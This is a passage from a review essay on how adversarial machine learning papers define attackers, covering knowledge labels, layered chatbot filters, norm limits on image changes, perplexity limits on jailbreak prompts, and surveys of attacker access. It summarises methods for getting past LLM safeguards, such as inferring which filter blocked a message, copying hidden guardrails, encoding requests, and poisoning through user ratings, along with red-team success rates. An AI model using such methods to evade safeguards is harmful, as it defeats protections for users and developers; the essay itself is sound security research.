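| Suya | Black-box | No knowledge of the parameters | Models already trained for the same task |
| Co | Black-box | None | None, not even similar data |

Papers label the attacker's knowledge inconsistently. Shan's white-box attacker and Hui's grey-box attacker know almost the same things. Suya's black-box attacker starts with trained surrogates, while Co's black-box attacker has no data to train one. Apruzzese and colleagues found that one paper uses "no-box" for an attacker who knows nothing, and another uses it for an attacker who cannot query the model but has a surrogate and some of the training data. Suya's paper also uses "access" inconsistently, stating in a single sentence that the attacker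 has no access to the target model and that he has access to it through an API. Most papers say that the attacker receives "a probability" but not whether that means one score or the scores for every label.

Four of the twelve questions were about the attacker's knowledge and access. The reviewers allowed three answers about the model, two about whether the attacker knows what kind of input the model takes, four about the output and six about the training data. These answers combine to describe 144 possible attackers, while the literature has three labels. Many of the combinations would make little sense, but the papers still differed so much that the reviewers declined to report any trend in what attackers know.

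This confusion can change which attack looks best. If one black-box attack succeeds more often than another, it may be a better method, or it may assume the attacker has more information. Suya later led a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (2023), which sorts them by how detailed the target's feedback is, whether the attacker can send queries, and the quantity and quality of the attacker's other data. Using this scheme, the survey team added surrogate models to an attack that another paper claimed to have beaten, and overturned that claim.

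Language-model researchers have inherited the terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box", and they also use them inconsistently. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a black-box attacker sees the model's text but not its weights, gradients or logits (the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities). *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) use "grey-box" for an attacker who also sees log probabilities. *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts* (2025) says that grey-box attacks often use the output of API calls, which is all that most black-box attackers have. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025), a study of layered safeguards, defines white-box access as seeing the logits and being able to compute gradients, but its own white-box attack uses only the logits.

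Even a "strictly black-box" attacker may know some of a system's internal details. In *The Trojan Example* (2025), the attacker may know part of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, although the attack does not depend on it. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) also calls its attacker "strict black-box", but assumes that when he works through a web page, he knows the template the system uses to mark who is speaking. The paper argues that an attacker could work out the template by experiment. That may well be true, but it would add a step that a defender could try to block.

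### What is the box?

Apruzzese and colleagues also ask what the "box" contains. Researchers usually mean the model, but an attacker faces a system in which the model is one component. Someone who knows every weight of the model but nothing about the preprocessing has perfect knowledge of the model and limited knowledge of the system. Some papers confuse the two. One paper about attacking "real world object detectors" defines white-box and black-box by knowledge of the model alone. Nearly 80% of the 88 papers tested a single model without building any of the system around it.

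Facebook's defences against spam show how much this can leave out. One of the team worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, and the paper describes four layers that a spammer must get past. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual patterns of activity. The fourth contains the classifiers that researchers usually attack, which examine the content of a post. A spammer with a perfect copy of the nudity detector would still know nothing about the first three layers. When a post fails to appear, he usually cannot tell which layer stopped it, and Facebook may also wait before acting. The review calls such systems "invisible", because the people they act on may not learn that anything has happened. None of the 88 papers attacked such a system.

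An attacker can also beat the system without fooling the model. The attack in Xiao's paper targets the step that rescales images before they reach the model. Rescaling turns the original image into a picture of something else, which the model then labels correctly. A test that fed images straight to the model would miss this attack.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) came to a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They found that weaknesses often came from the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have removed them. But even attackers who knew every software component and all the model's parameters seldom succeeded at the first attempt. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that a system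 should stop answering someone who has sent several bad inputs. Tests on an isolated model would not show the benefit of this measure.

Knowledge of the system is also different from expertise in the subject, so an attacker with zero knowledge of the system may still be quite capable. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The contestants knew only that the detectors took web pages and returned a probability. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and at least the top three relied on their knowledge of how web pages work. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a threat model should state what the attacker knows about the system and assume that the attacker is an expert in the field.

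### A chatbot described part by part

The review's remedy is to drop the box labels. Authors should name each component, say whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of it, and say whether he can read it or write to it. They should also say exactly what the system returns. Suppose a company runs a chatbot in which an input filter checks the user's message, a model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer. A description of one possible attacker, an ordinary subscriber, might look like this:

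| Component | Knowledge | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Limited: knows which public model the company adapted, but not the final weights | Whether the filter blocked a message | Nothing |
| System prompt | Perfect: somebody leaked it | The full text | Nothing |
| Model | Limited: knows its name and published description | The text of replies, without probabilities | Nothing |
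| Training data | Zero | Nothing | A little: the company trains on users' ratings of replies |
| Output filter | Zero: does not know that it exists | Nothing, since a withheld answer looks like a refusal | Nothing |

The attacker can also send any message to the whole system. Most papers would call him a black-box attacker, but that label leaves out that he knows the leaked system prompt, can practise on a public model related to the input filter, and might try poisoning through the ratings.

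McKenzie and colleagues describe another kind of knowledge, which is whether the attacker can tell the components apart. They distinguish three cases:

- With separable access, the attacker can run each filter and the model on its own.
- With semi-separable access, he must send every message through the whole chain but can tell which part stopped it. The system may use a fixed sentence for blocked messages, or a quick refusal may give away that the input filter was responsible.
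- With inseparable access, he sees only the final result.

Someone with separable access can run the model alone, so he has no need to get past its filters. The researchers include this kind of access anyway because an attacker may have it to a similar system and carry over what he learns. Some companies also offer their filters as a separate service.

The study tested two of these settings on a chain built from open models, using requests that were plainly harmful. The best of the existing attacks never succeeded. An attack designed for semi-separable access succeeded on 71% of requests, and one prepared on a substitute chain succeeded on 33%. The difference can't be attributed solely to hiding which part blocked a message, because the two attacks differed in other ways. To save time, the researchers chose the strongest candidates for the second attack by testing them on the target's individual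 components. An attacker with inseparable access could not have done this, so the 33% reflects an attacker with slightly more information than that setting allows. The researchers believe the attack would still work without this shortcut.

Several other recent papers on layered safeguards specify fairly precisely what the attacker does not know. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) assumes a target with input filters, a model trained to refuse, and output checks. Its attacker has only public information and does not know the target's architecture, parameters, training data, system prompt, or filter rules and logic. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) makes similar assumptions about a small filter in front of a larger model.

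*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of attacker but does not specify which of them its filter should withstand. A black-box attacker works by trial and error, while a grey-box attacker might benefit from technical documentation. The filter stopped 92% of jailbreak prompts produced with ten attack methods, but a reader cannot tell whether that rate would apply to an attacker who had read the documentation.

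A test can also give the defence information that it would not have in use. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, put one text filter in front of two open models and sent them encoded harmful requests, 100 at a time. When the filter read what the attacker had sent, it blocked 28 to 30 of the 100, and the model itself refused another 34 to 44. When the researchers gave the filter the original request in plain words, it blocked 98, and the attack success rate fell from between 25% and 48% to 1%. No real filter sees the plain request, because the attacker encodes it to hide it. The mistake is easy to make with the reference code for one defence, which has a single field for the prompt and so cannot distinguish the attacker's message from the benchmark's record of what the attacker wanted. The researchers found the same gap in four other published test programs. For another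 defence, correcting the error reduced the largest measured benefit from 63 percentage points to 3.

### Defences that rely on ignorance

Most of the defence papers in the review assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. A few test only against attackers who know less. Some researchers regard this as security through obscurity, which protects a system only until the secret gets out. Apruzzese and colleagues disagree, arguing that few real attackers have perfect knowledge, that a defence against likely attackers is worth having, and that it is unfair to reject a paper merely because it assumes an attacker with less than perfect knowledge.

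An anonymous reviewer of their own paper considered it reasonable for a defence to assume that the attacker can only send queries, but unreasonable for it to work only because the attacker does not know what the defender is doing. The authors accepted this distinction, which they printed in an appendix, and I think it settles most of the dispute. It is sensible to assume that an attacker lacks the weights of a model that never leaves the company's servers, but much riskier to assume that he will never find out how a filter works.

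*NeuroFilter* (2026) proposes a filter for assistants that handle private information, and makes reasonable assumptions about the attacker's access. The attacker can choose each message based on earlier replies, but cannot see inside the model or read the system prompt or the documents that the assistant retrieves. The paper justifies these limits on the grounds that users of a hosted assistant have the same access. It would still be useful to know whether the filter works against an attacker who has read the paper.

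Attackers may soon learn about a filter that was kept secret from them. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) sets out tests for whether a system uses a particular known filter and whether that filter sits before or after the model. The tester starts with no knowledge of either. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes how to copy a hidden filter through model stealing. Attackers can practise on even an imperfect copy. A secret that attackers can extract with queries is a poor basis for a security claim under Carlini and colleagues' test.

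An attacker who knows little about a model may do almost as well as one who knows more. The review cites work by Song and Mittal on membership inference, in which the gap between white-box and black-box attacks was much smaller than earlier estimates. If so, keeping details of the model secret does little to defend it.

Hiding details of a system's defenses can still be worthwhile. McKenzie and colleagues report that the API for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which stage had blocked a message, and that an attacker could infer this for GPT-5 over a series of queries. They advise companies to make all refusals look alike and to run every message through every stage, so that response times don't reveal which one blocked it. This would hinder attackers at modest cost. They also warn that such leaks are common in real systems and hard to close completely, so a company should not rely on concealment when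 it states how secure its system is.

One paper the review praises proposes FlowLens, a system that classifies network traffic. Like the 2013 evasion study by Biggio and colleagues, it tests attackers with increasing knowledge, starting with those who do not know that FlowLens exists. These attackers fail, as expected, but according to the review, the result matters because attacks that need so little knowledge are the most likely in practice.

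### Closed systems that change without notice

Researchers outside a company usually have to study its chatbot through the public interface. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) points out that providers can change the models and safety layers behind that interface without announcing a new version, even as a side effect of unrelated work. It therefore gives the dates of its tests, 20 August to 10 September 2025, and describes its results as snapshots. Repeating each trial accounts for random variation, but not for later changes to the system.

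A successful attack on such a system proves that it was vulnerable on that day, but not which part was at fault. For example, Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack that altered certain characters to make Google Translate produce wrong translations. Nobody outside Google could say whether the fault lay in the model or in the preprocessing. Refusals are just as hard to trace. Zhang and colleagues used open models for their experiments on what the filter reads, because a commercial API might have had another filter that they did not know about.

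Outsiders can sometimes detect that a model has changed, and the smallest change they can detect depends on the form of the output. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token and compare the average log probabilities over time. This can reveal one step of further training at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but only if the provider returns log probabilities. *You've Changed* (2025) detects changes from generated text, which every provider returns. A developer cannot use it to determine whether a change in the model is why an application has started to behave differently.

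It is harder to find out which model is running. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an API's answers with those of a genuine copy of the model run locally, so it works only for models whose weights the tester can obtain. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a dishonest provider could recognise test questions and route them to the model it advertises. If a company is honest but secretive, the tester has to rely on the model's name and the date.

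Failed attacks are the hardest results to interpret. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a search for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as jailbreaks that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. The search found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For the last two, it gives only a minimum cost, which is the least an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend. An attacker with a better method might spend less.

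*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker and counted a reply as harmful if at least four of five judges confirmed it. The attacker obtained 620 harmful replies from Fable 5, which had yielded no universal jailbreaks. The two results are compatible because an attack can succeed hundreds of times without being reliable enough to count as universal. The newer Fable 5.1 produced 1,282 harmful replies to half as many families of attack, so a customer who judged it by the result for Fable 5 would have been too optimistic.

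## What the attacker may put in

A perturbation bound is a numerical limit on how far an attacker may change an input. In research on image classifiers, it usually makes up the whole of the attacker's capability. Given an image $x$, the attacker may submit any image in the set

$$S(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the limit and $p$ selects a way of measuring the change. To a computer, an image is a long list of numbers. With $p = \infty$, the size of a change is the largest alteration to any one number, so the attacker may alter all of them a little. With $p = 2$, it is the Euclidean distance, which lets the attacker alter a few numbers a lot or many numbers slightly. With $p = 0$, it is how many numbers the attacker has altered, by whatever amount. The choice depends on the task. Carlini and colleagues suggest $p = 0$ for inputs made of yes-or-no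 features, and point out that for malware the size of the change may not matter at all, as long as the program still does its damage.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier $f$ labels correctly for every permitted alteration:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x') = y_i \ \text{for all}\ x' \in S(x_i)\}.$$

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly for every altered version $x'$ the attacker may submit. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, a benchmark for image classifiers, researchers generally cannot compute this number exactly. An attack gives an upper limit by finding failures, and a mathematical proof gives a lower one. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 unaltered images correctly, an attack fools it on 30 of those, and a proof shows that no allowed change can fool it on 40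 others. Its robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%, and a better attack or a better proof would narrow the range. In 2021, the best classifier in the benchmark's main test on small photographs labelled 92.2% of the unaltered images correctly, and at most 66.6% when an attacker could change them.

### Two limits on one photograph

The photographs in that test come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1. Croce and colleagues use two limits for them, 8/255 per value ($p = \infty$) and a Euclidean distance of 0.5 ($p = 2$). The 255 is there because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the per-value limit lets the attacker move each value by eight steps. An attacker who moves every value that far produces a Euclidean change of

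$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 55.4 \times 0.0314 \approx 1.74,$$

which is more than three times the Euclidean limit. But the attacker under the Euclidean limit can do things that the per-value limit forbids.

| Change to the photograph | Within 8/255 per value? | Within a Euclidean distance of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 steps | Yes | No (1.74) |
| Every value moves by 2 steps | Yes | Yes (0.43) |
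| 254 of the 3,072 values move by 8 steps | Yes | Yes (just under 0.5) |
| One value moves by 100 steps | No | Yes (0.39) |

Two papers that both defend against "small changes" may assume different attackers, and a result for one attacker may not hold for the other. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) reports experiments on models trained to have a guarantee when the attacker can change each pixel value only by a limited amount. When the limit was instead on the Euclidean size of the whole change, for more than 99% of the test images the proofs could not rule out an error. The attacks the researchers tried caused errors on far fewer images, so the models may have been fairly robust to Euclidean changes, though nobody had proved it.

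The size of the limit also matters. Among the defences that Dong and colleagues collected, the intended per-value limits run from 2/255 to 16/255, so one paper's attacker can move every value eight times as far as another's. Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of defences depends on the limit, and *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that even a slightly larger or smaller $\epsilon$ can change the ranking. That paper recommends plotting robust accuracy against $\epsilon$ and comparing the whole curves, as Dong and colleagues do.

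A limit can also be too large to make sense. Croce and colleagues take their limits from earlier work, which chose them so that the correct label should stay the same throughout $S(x)$. With a limit of 0.5 per value, an attacker could turn every photograph into the same uniform grey. Any label a classifier gave that grey square would be right for only one of the ten classes, so no classifier could have a robust accuracy above 10%, however good it was.

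### Do real attackers keep to small changes?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that hardly any real attacker would accept a norm limit on changes to an input. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers that use what they call the "standard rules", in which the attacker receives a random image from the data, changes it within a norm limit, and wins if the classifier gets it wrong. Many of the papers present this as a security problem. To test that claim, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may submit and looked for a real example of each kind.

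| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirate streaming a boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Anything that looks like a real input | A banned visitor in disguise, with cameras looking for his face and guards looking for odd behaviour |
| Anything that carries a payload | Spam or malware |
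| Anything at all | A thief holding up objects to a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition |

A video pirate can try to evade a detector by cropping the picture or filming it off a television screen, since his viewers don't mind either. A subtler change would help him a little, perhaps because the detector's owners would take longer to notice it, but he can make a cruder one if that fails.

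Gilmer and colleagues also examined the papers' own examples. The most common was a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car miss it. An attacker can instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway. Another example was a number plate altered to fool a traffic camera. If a driver contests a ticket, a person will look at the photograph, so the driver would do better with something that also hides the plate from people, such as simulated mud.

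The standard rules also leave out what may be the easiest attack, which is to submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call it the test set attack. The leading classifier of 2021 mislabels 7.8% of unaltered photographs, so an attacker with no skill would need about thirteen tries on average. Many of the defences in the survey increase the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier.

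A norm also doesn't measure what people notice. Hardly anyone will see that a picture has shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift changes values by up to 255 steps along every edge between black and white. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence of the time for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against changes that are obvious but don't affect the content. Other researchers had failed to break this defence within its limit of 0.3 per value. When the attack could change background pixels by any amount, but only those at some distance from the digit, robust accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the classifier, after a median of six tries.

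Two years later Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to deployed systems, also concluded that most of the attackers who mattered could not make tiny, exact changes to a model's input and did not have to keep their changes small. A customer of an online image-recognition service controls every pixel, so he can replace the whole picture. Somebody who wants to deceive a car cannot control the pixels and has to project an image onto the road or put up a physical object. Even *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), which defends research on norm limits, concedes that a norm-limited attacker is too weak because it can make only small changes, and too strong because it can make them exactly.

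### The case for an artificial limit

The usual defence of testing only small changes is that robustness to them is necessary for security, though not sufficient. Croce and colleagues make this argument, and Carlini and colleagues rely on it when they argue that a model which fails the restricted test will almost certainly fail a realistic one. If the set $S(x)$ of small changes is part of the set $T(x)$ of inputs a realistic attacker can submit, then a classifier that is right on all of $T(x)$ must be right on all of $S(x)$. This condition holds for an attacker who controls every pixel. It does not hold for an attacker with a projector, because no projector can produce most of the faint patterns in $S(x)$. A classifier could in principle be weak against those patterns and still be safe on the road. For physical attacks, then, Carlini and colleagues' "almost certainly" is a judgement from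 experience.

Another defence is that the field needs a problem everyone can work on, even an artificial one. According to *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, nobody can formalise similarity of meaning, so a more realistic limit would be hard to write down. Croce and colleagues add that robust models have been useful outside security, for instance by making a network's decisions easier to interpret. Ian Goodfellow, who helped to introduce the norm limit, also co-wrote the Gilmer paper, which explains that he and his colleagues had intended a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems.

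By 2018 the hope looked doubtful. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best defences, which trained directly against the norm limit, seemed not to generalise. Dong and colleagues later found that models trained this way held up under some threat models they had not trained for. That is encouraging, but the other attackers in their benchmark also had to keep to a norm limit, whereas the background attack on MNIST had none.

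Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on some points, and the paper prints his objections. He thought a designer should estimate how often a system will meet an attacker. If that share is $q$, the figure to maximise is

$$(1-q) \times \text{ordinary accuracy} + q \times \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model beats an undefended one only if $q$ is at least 7.1%. The calculation still assumes that every attacker obeys the norm limit, so it helps only a designer who already believes in the threat model. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers either to base their rules on a real system and its real attackers, or to present work on small changes as machine learning research with a motive other than security.

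### Why jailbreaks have no such limit

In image classification, the norm limit keeps the altered picture close enough to the original that the right answer stays the same. Without the limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, but the answer "dog" would then be correct, so the attack would have achieved nothing.

With a jailbreak, the right answer does not depend on the input. A model that should never give instructions for making a nerve agent should not give them in reply to a polite question, a story about a chemist, a hundred pages of dialogue or a string of symbols. So nothing ties the attacker to an original prompt, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, and researchers almost always let the attacker type anything. A rule such as "change at most five words of the request" would be just as precise as a norm limit, but the right answer would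 stay the same without it.

Some researchers also let the attacker change the model, by training it further or deleting some of its parameters. This would be pointless to study for an image classifier, since the attacker could train it to be wrong. But researchers count such changes as a real attack on a language model, because an attacker who wants forbidden information from it may not care what else the changes break.

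If there is no limit on the prompt, an attacker can paste a harmful text into it and ask the model to repeat it. The model should not repeat the text, but if it does, the attacker has learned nothing and the experiment has revealed no new weakness. Rando and colleagues know of no accepted rule for deciding which prompts should count.

### Six research areas compared

*Position* argues more broadly that current research problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones with classifiers. Its authors include Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who between them have broken many published defences. The paper covers six areas of research and describes the difficulties its authors see in each.

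| Research area | Defining success | Bounding attacks | Delimiting data | Searching for attacks | Principled defences | Measuring harm and usefulness | Reproducing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Models that resist further training | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Poisoning and backdoors | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Prompt injection | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
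| Membership inference | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | ✓ |
| Unlearning | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |

The marks are the authors' judgements, and some are debatable. For example, the table marks success as hard to define for prompt injection, but according to the text, the attacker's goal there is often clear and researchers can measure success directly, as AgentDojo does.

Membership inference has the fewest marks, but it faces a basic difficulty. A model may know much of the plot of a Harry Potter novel because it trained on the book or on reviews and encyclopaedia articles, so it is unclear what it means for the book to be "in" the training data. Researchers can train one copy of a small classifier with an item and another without it, then compare them. Doing the same for a large language model would mean repeating a training run that can cost millions of dollars.

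Unlearning, or making a trained model forget something, originally meant removing the influence of one training item so that the result matched a model that had never seen it. Exact methods exist for that. Researchers now want to remove whole subjects, such as dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, while keeping virology intact, but nobody has defined where virology ends and the dangerous knowledge begins. A model that no longer states a fact may also still contain it, and further training can bring it back.

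Poisoning is harder to study in language models because they are trained in several stages, and a later stage can overwrite what an attacker planted in an earlier one. Research on models that resist further training assumes an attacker who can change both the input and the model's parameters, which makes him strictly more powerful than one who can change only the input. He can often adjust a thousand times as many parameters as there are values in an input, which gives evaluators more ways to make mistakes.

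Without a bound, the problems are harder both to define and to solve. A mathematical guarantee has to cover every permitted input, so it needs a defined set such as $S(x)$. Finding the worst input is also harder. For an image, a computer can follow the gradient, but text is made of separate tokens, and nobody can express "harmful" as a formula to maximise. Rando and colleagues say that people still find stronger jailbreaks than automated methods do, though the comparison they cite dates from 2024. They also say that evaluation is difficult because judges of harmfulness are unreliable and commercial models change without notice.

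### Four replies to the pessimists

One of the four objections that Rando and colleagues answer is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They largely accept this, but reply in their conclusion that researchers who cannot make progress on narrow, formal problems have little hope of making progress on broad ones. That reply assumes that progress on the broad problems requires progress on the narrow ones. But a company can make its chatbot harder to attack by adding filters and banning accounts, without a classifier that withstands changes of 8/255.

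Some argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, while an image classifier has to keep recognising guacamole and never mistake a cat for it. Rando and colleagues respond that the same forbidden knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Some recent defences monitor the model's internal activity for signs of a forbidden answer. Similar detectors for altered images seemed to work until people designed attacks against them, and researchers have already bypassed some of the new defences.

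The third objection is that several imperfect safeguards together may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that combining safeguards has protected users, but they worry that because such systems are complicated and secret, outsiders cannot test them properly and weaknesses may stay hidden until somebody exploits them.

The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of average attacks, but say that the worst case has barely improved and that most models still produce harmful output under attack. The 2026 results on Claude Fable 5 fit both views, because the attacks produced no universal jailbreak but did produce hundreds of harmful replies. Which result matters more depends on whether the attacker in the threat model needs a reliable method or only one answer.

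The 2025 workshop version, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, does not list this fourth objection. A year later the title became *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, but the argument changed much less. It supports the earlier title better, because researchers who cannot measure progress reliably also cannot be sure that there has been none.

Both versions recommend that papers say whether they study a real vulnerability or a formal sub-problem, and that reviewers judge them accordingly. A paper about a real vulnerability can be valuable even with a vague definition of harm, as long as the danger is clear and immediate. A paper that aims at scientific understanding should choose a problem narrow enough to define exactly, as image research did with the norm limit. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for something close to this eight years earlier,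 but they were mainly worried about well-defined problems that no real attacker poses. Rando and colleagues worry more about real threats that still lack a precise definition.

### A limit on how unusual a prompt may be

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) propose a formal limit on prompts. Some jailbreaks contain gibberish that no ordinary user would type, and others are fluent. To compare them fairly, the researchers require every prompt to look like text somebody might have written. They measure this with perplexity, which is high when tokens are unlikely given the ones before them.

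Earlier filters used a language model to calculate perplexity. Boreiko and colleagues instead count how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, computer code and other text. The counts give a probability $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$ that token $w_n$ follows token $w_{n-1}$. They add one to every count, so that a pair which never occurs gets a tiny probability rather than zero. For any eight tokens in a row, the perplexity is

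$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7},$$

and a prompt is within the limit if this stays below 38,276 for every run of eight tokens. The researchers chose the number so that 99.9% of natural text would pass.

This is a generous limit. Suppose that most pairs in a run have a probability of 1 in 100, and that a pair that never occurs has a probability of 1 in a billion. A run with two of these rare pairs has a perplexity of 10,000 and passes, while a run with three has a perplexity of 100,000 and fails. An attacker can therefore use some gibberish if he spreads it out.

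Boreiko and colleagues also specify that the attacker sends one message, may know the model's parameters, and cannot remove the developer's safety instructions or write the beginning of the model's reply. They ran five attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests, first without the limit and then with the attacks redesigned to satisfy it.

| Attack | How it builds the prompt | Average success without the limit | Average success when adapted to the limit |
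|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random search for text to add to the request | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Search for added text using gradients | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Fluent text in front of the request | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | A second language model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Fluent text after the request | 10% | 10% |

The limit works well as a basis for comparison. Researchers had tended to dismiss PRS and GCG as impractical because a simple filter catches their gibberish, and the filter did reduce the success of the original versions to nearly zero. But when all five attacks had to meet the same limit, PRS was still far ahead, and GCG still had a higher average than the attacks designed to be fluent. Papers that each tested their own attack under different rules could not have shown this.

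At this setting, the limit is a weak defence that lowers the best attack's success rate by only seven percentage points on average. A tighter limit, set so that 95% of natural text would pass, does more. Under it, PRS could hardly exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B, compared with 63% at the original setting. But a company using the tighter limit would reject about one ordinary text in twenty instead of one in a thousand. The tighter limit also did little to stop attacks from transferring between models. Prompts prepared on one model to satisfy various limits still worked about as well on most of the other models tested.

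A norm limit keeps a picture close to the original, which preserves the right answer, whereas a perplexity limit restricts only the form of the text. A well-written story that tricks the model into giving forbidden instructions easily stays within the perplexity limit. In the terms of Gilmer and colleagues, the attacker may submit anything that looks like a real input. But the perplexity limit avoids their main objection to the norm limit, because a company can enforce it. NVIDIA recommends a perplexity check for systems in commercial use, and an attacker who faces one has to keep within it.

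Whether the filter treats an input as real depends on the text that Boreiko and colleagues counted, which was meant to be entirely English. When they translated the 300 requests into other languages, without any attack, the filter rejected 68.7% of them in Finnish, 37.7% in French and 29.0% in German, compared with 0.3% in English. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean. They call the rejection rates relatively low for most of the grammatically simpler languages, in which they include French and German. A company with Finnish-speaking customers would have to recount with Finnish text before it could use the limit.

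## What the attacker can spend

Researchers seldom limit what an attacker may type into a language model, so they usually compare jailbreaks by the effort each one takes. Most count queries, although preparing a query can take anything from pasting a sentence to running a long calculation. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, therefore records queries, elapsed time and floating-point operations (FLOPs, the arithmetic steps a processor does) separately. An attack may use little of one and a lot of another. Papers on poisoning have a similar problem, since they can give the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data or as a number of documents.

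### How much outsiders can reach

Whether a budget is realistic depends on what companies let outsiders do. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who build AI systems in industry which parts of a system a third party could reach. They ran the anonymous questionnaire from April to July 2023 and compared the answers with what published attacks require.

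The six kinds of attack covered were poisoning, evasion, model stealing, membership inference, backdoors and attribute inference. Backdoors are a form of poisoning in which the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger. In attribute inference, the attacker works out properties of the training data from the model's parameters.

The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8% of participants, lets outsiders send queries and see the outputs but not access the training data or parameters. Another 25.1% give outsiders no access, 7.4% accept queries without showing the outputs, and 1.8% give access to all of these. A quarter of participants left at least one of the four access questions blank.

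| Attack | What an outsider must reach | Participants whose systems allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Inputs and parameters | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Parameters | 4.8% |

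All six threat models therefore apply somewhere, but the attacks that need training data or parameters fit few systems. Some of this access is also useless to the attacker. For example, 4.1% of participants publish the model along with its outputs, so nobody needs to steal it. But an attacker who cannot access a company's data set may still attack the company through public data sources or a ready-made model. Of the participants, 48.1% said they take third-party models and train them further.

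Grosse and colleagues put their margin of error at about 6%. That figure assumes a random sample, but the participants volunteered after seeing an advertisement on social media, in an online community or in a personal message. About 77% of their companies had headquarters in North America or Europe, and 70 people answered only part of the questionnaire. Participants described their own systems and may not know every way an attacker could get in. The researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey is a poor guide to products built on someone else's language model.

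### Queries

Grosse and colleagues mainly criticize researchers for being too generous to the attacker, particularly with queries and training data. They compared the participants' query limits with the number of queries that attacks needed in 11 black-box evasion papers and 40 model-stealing papers.

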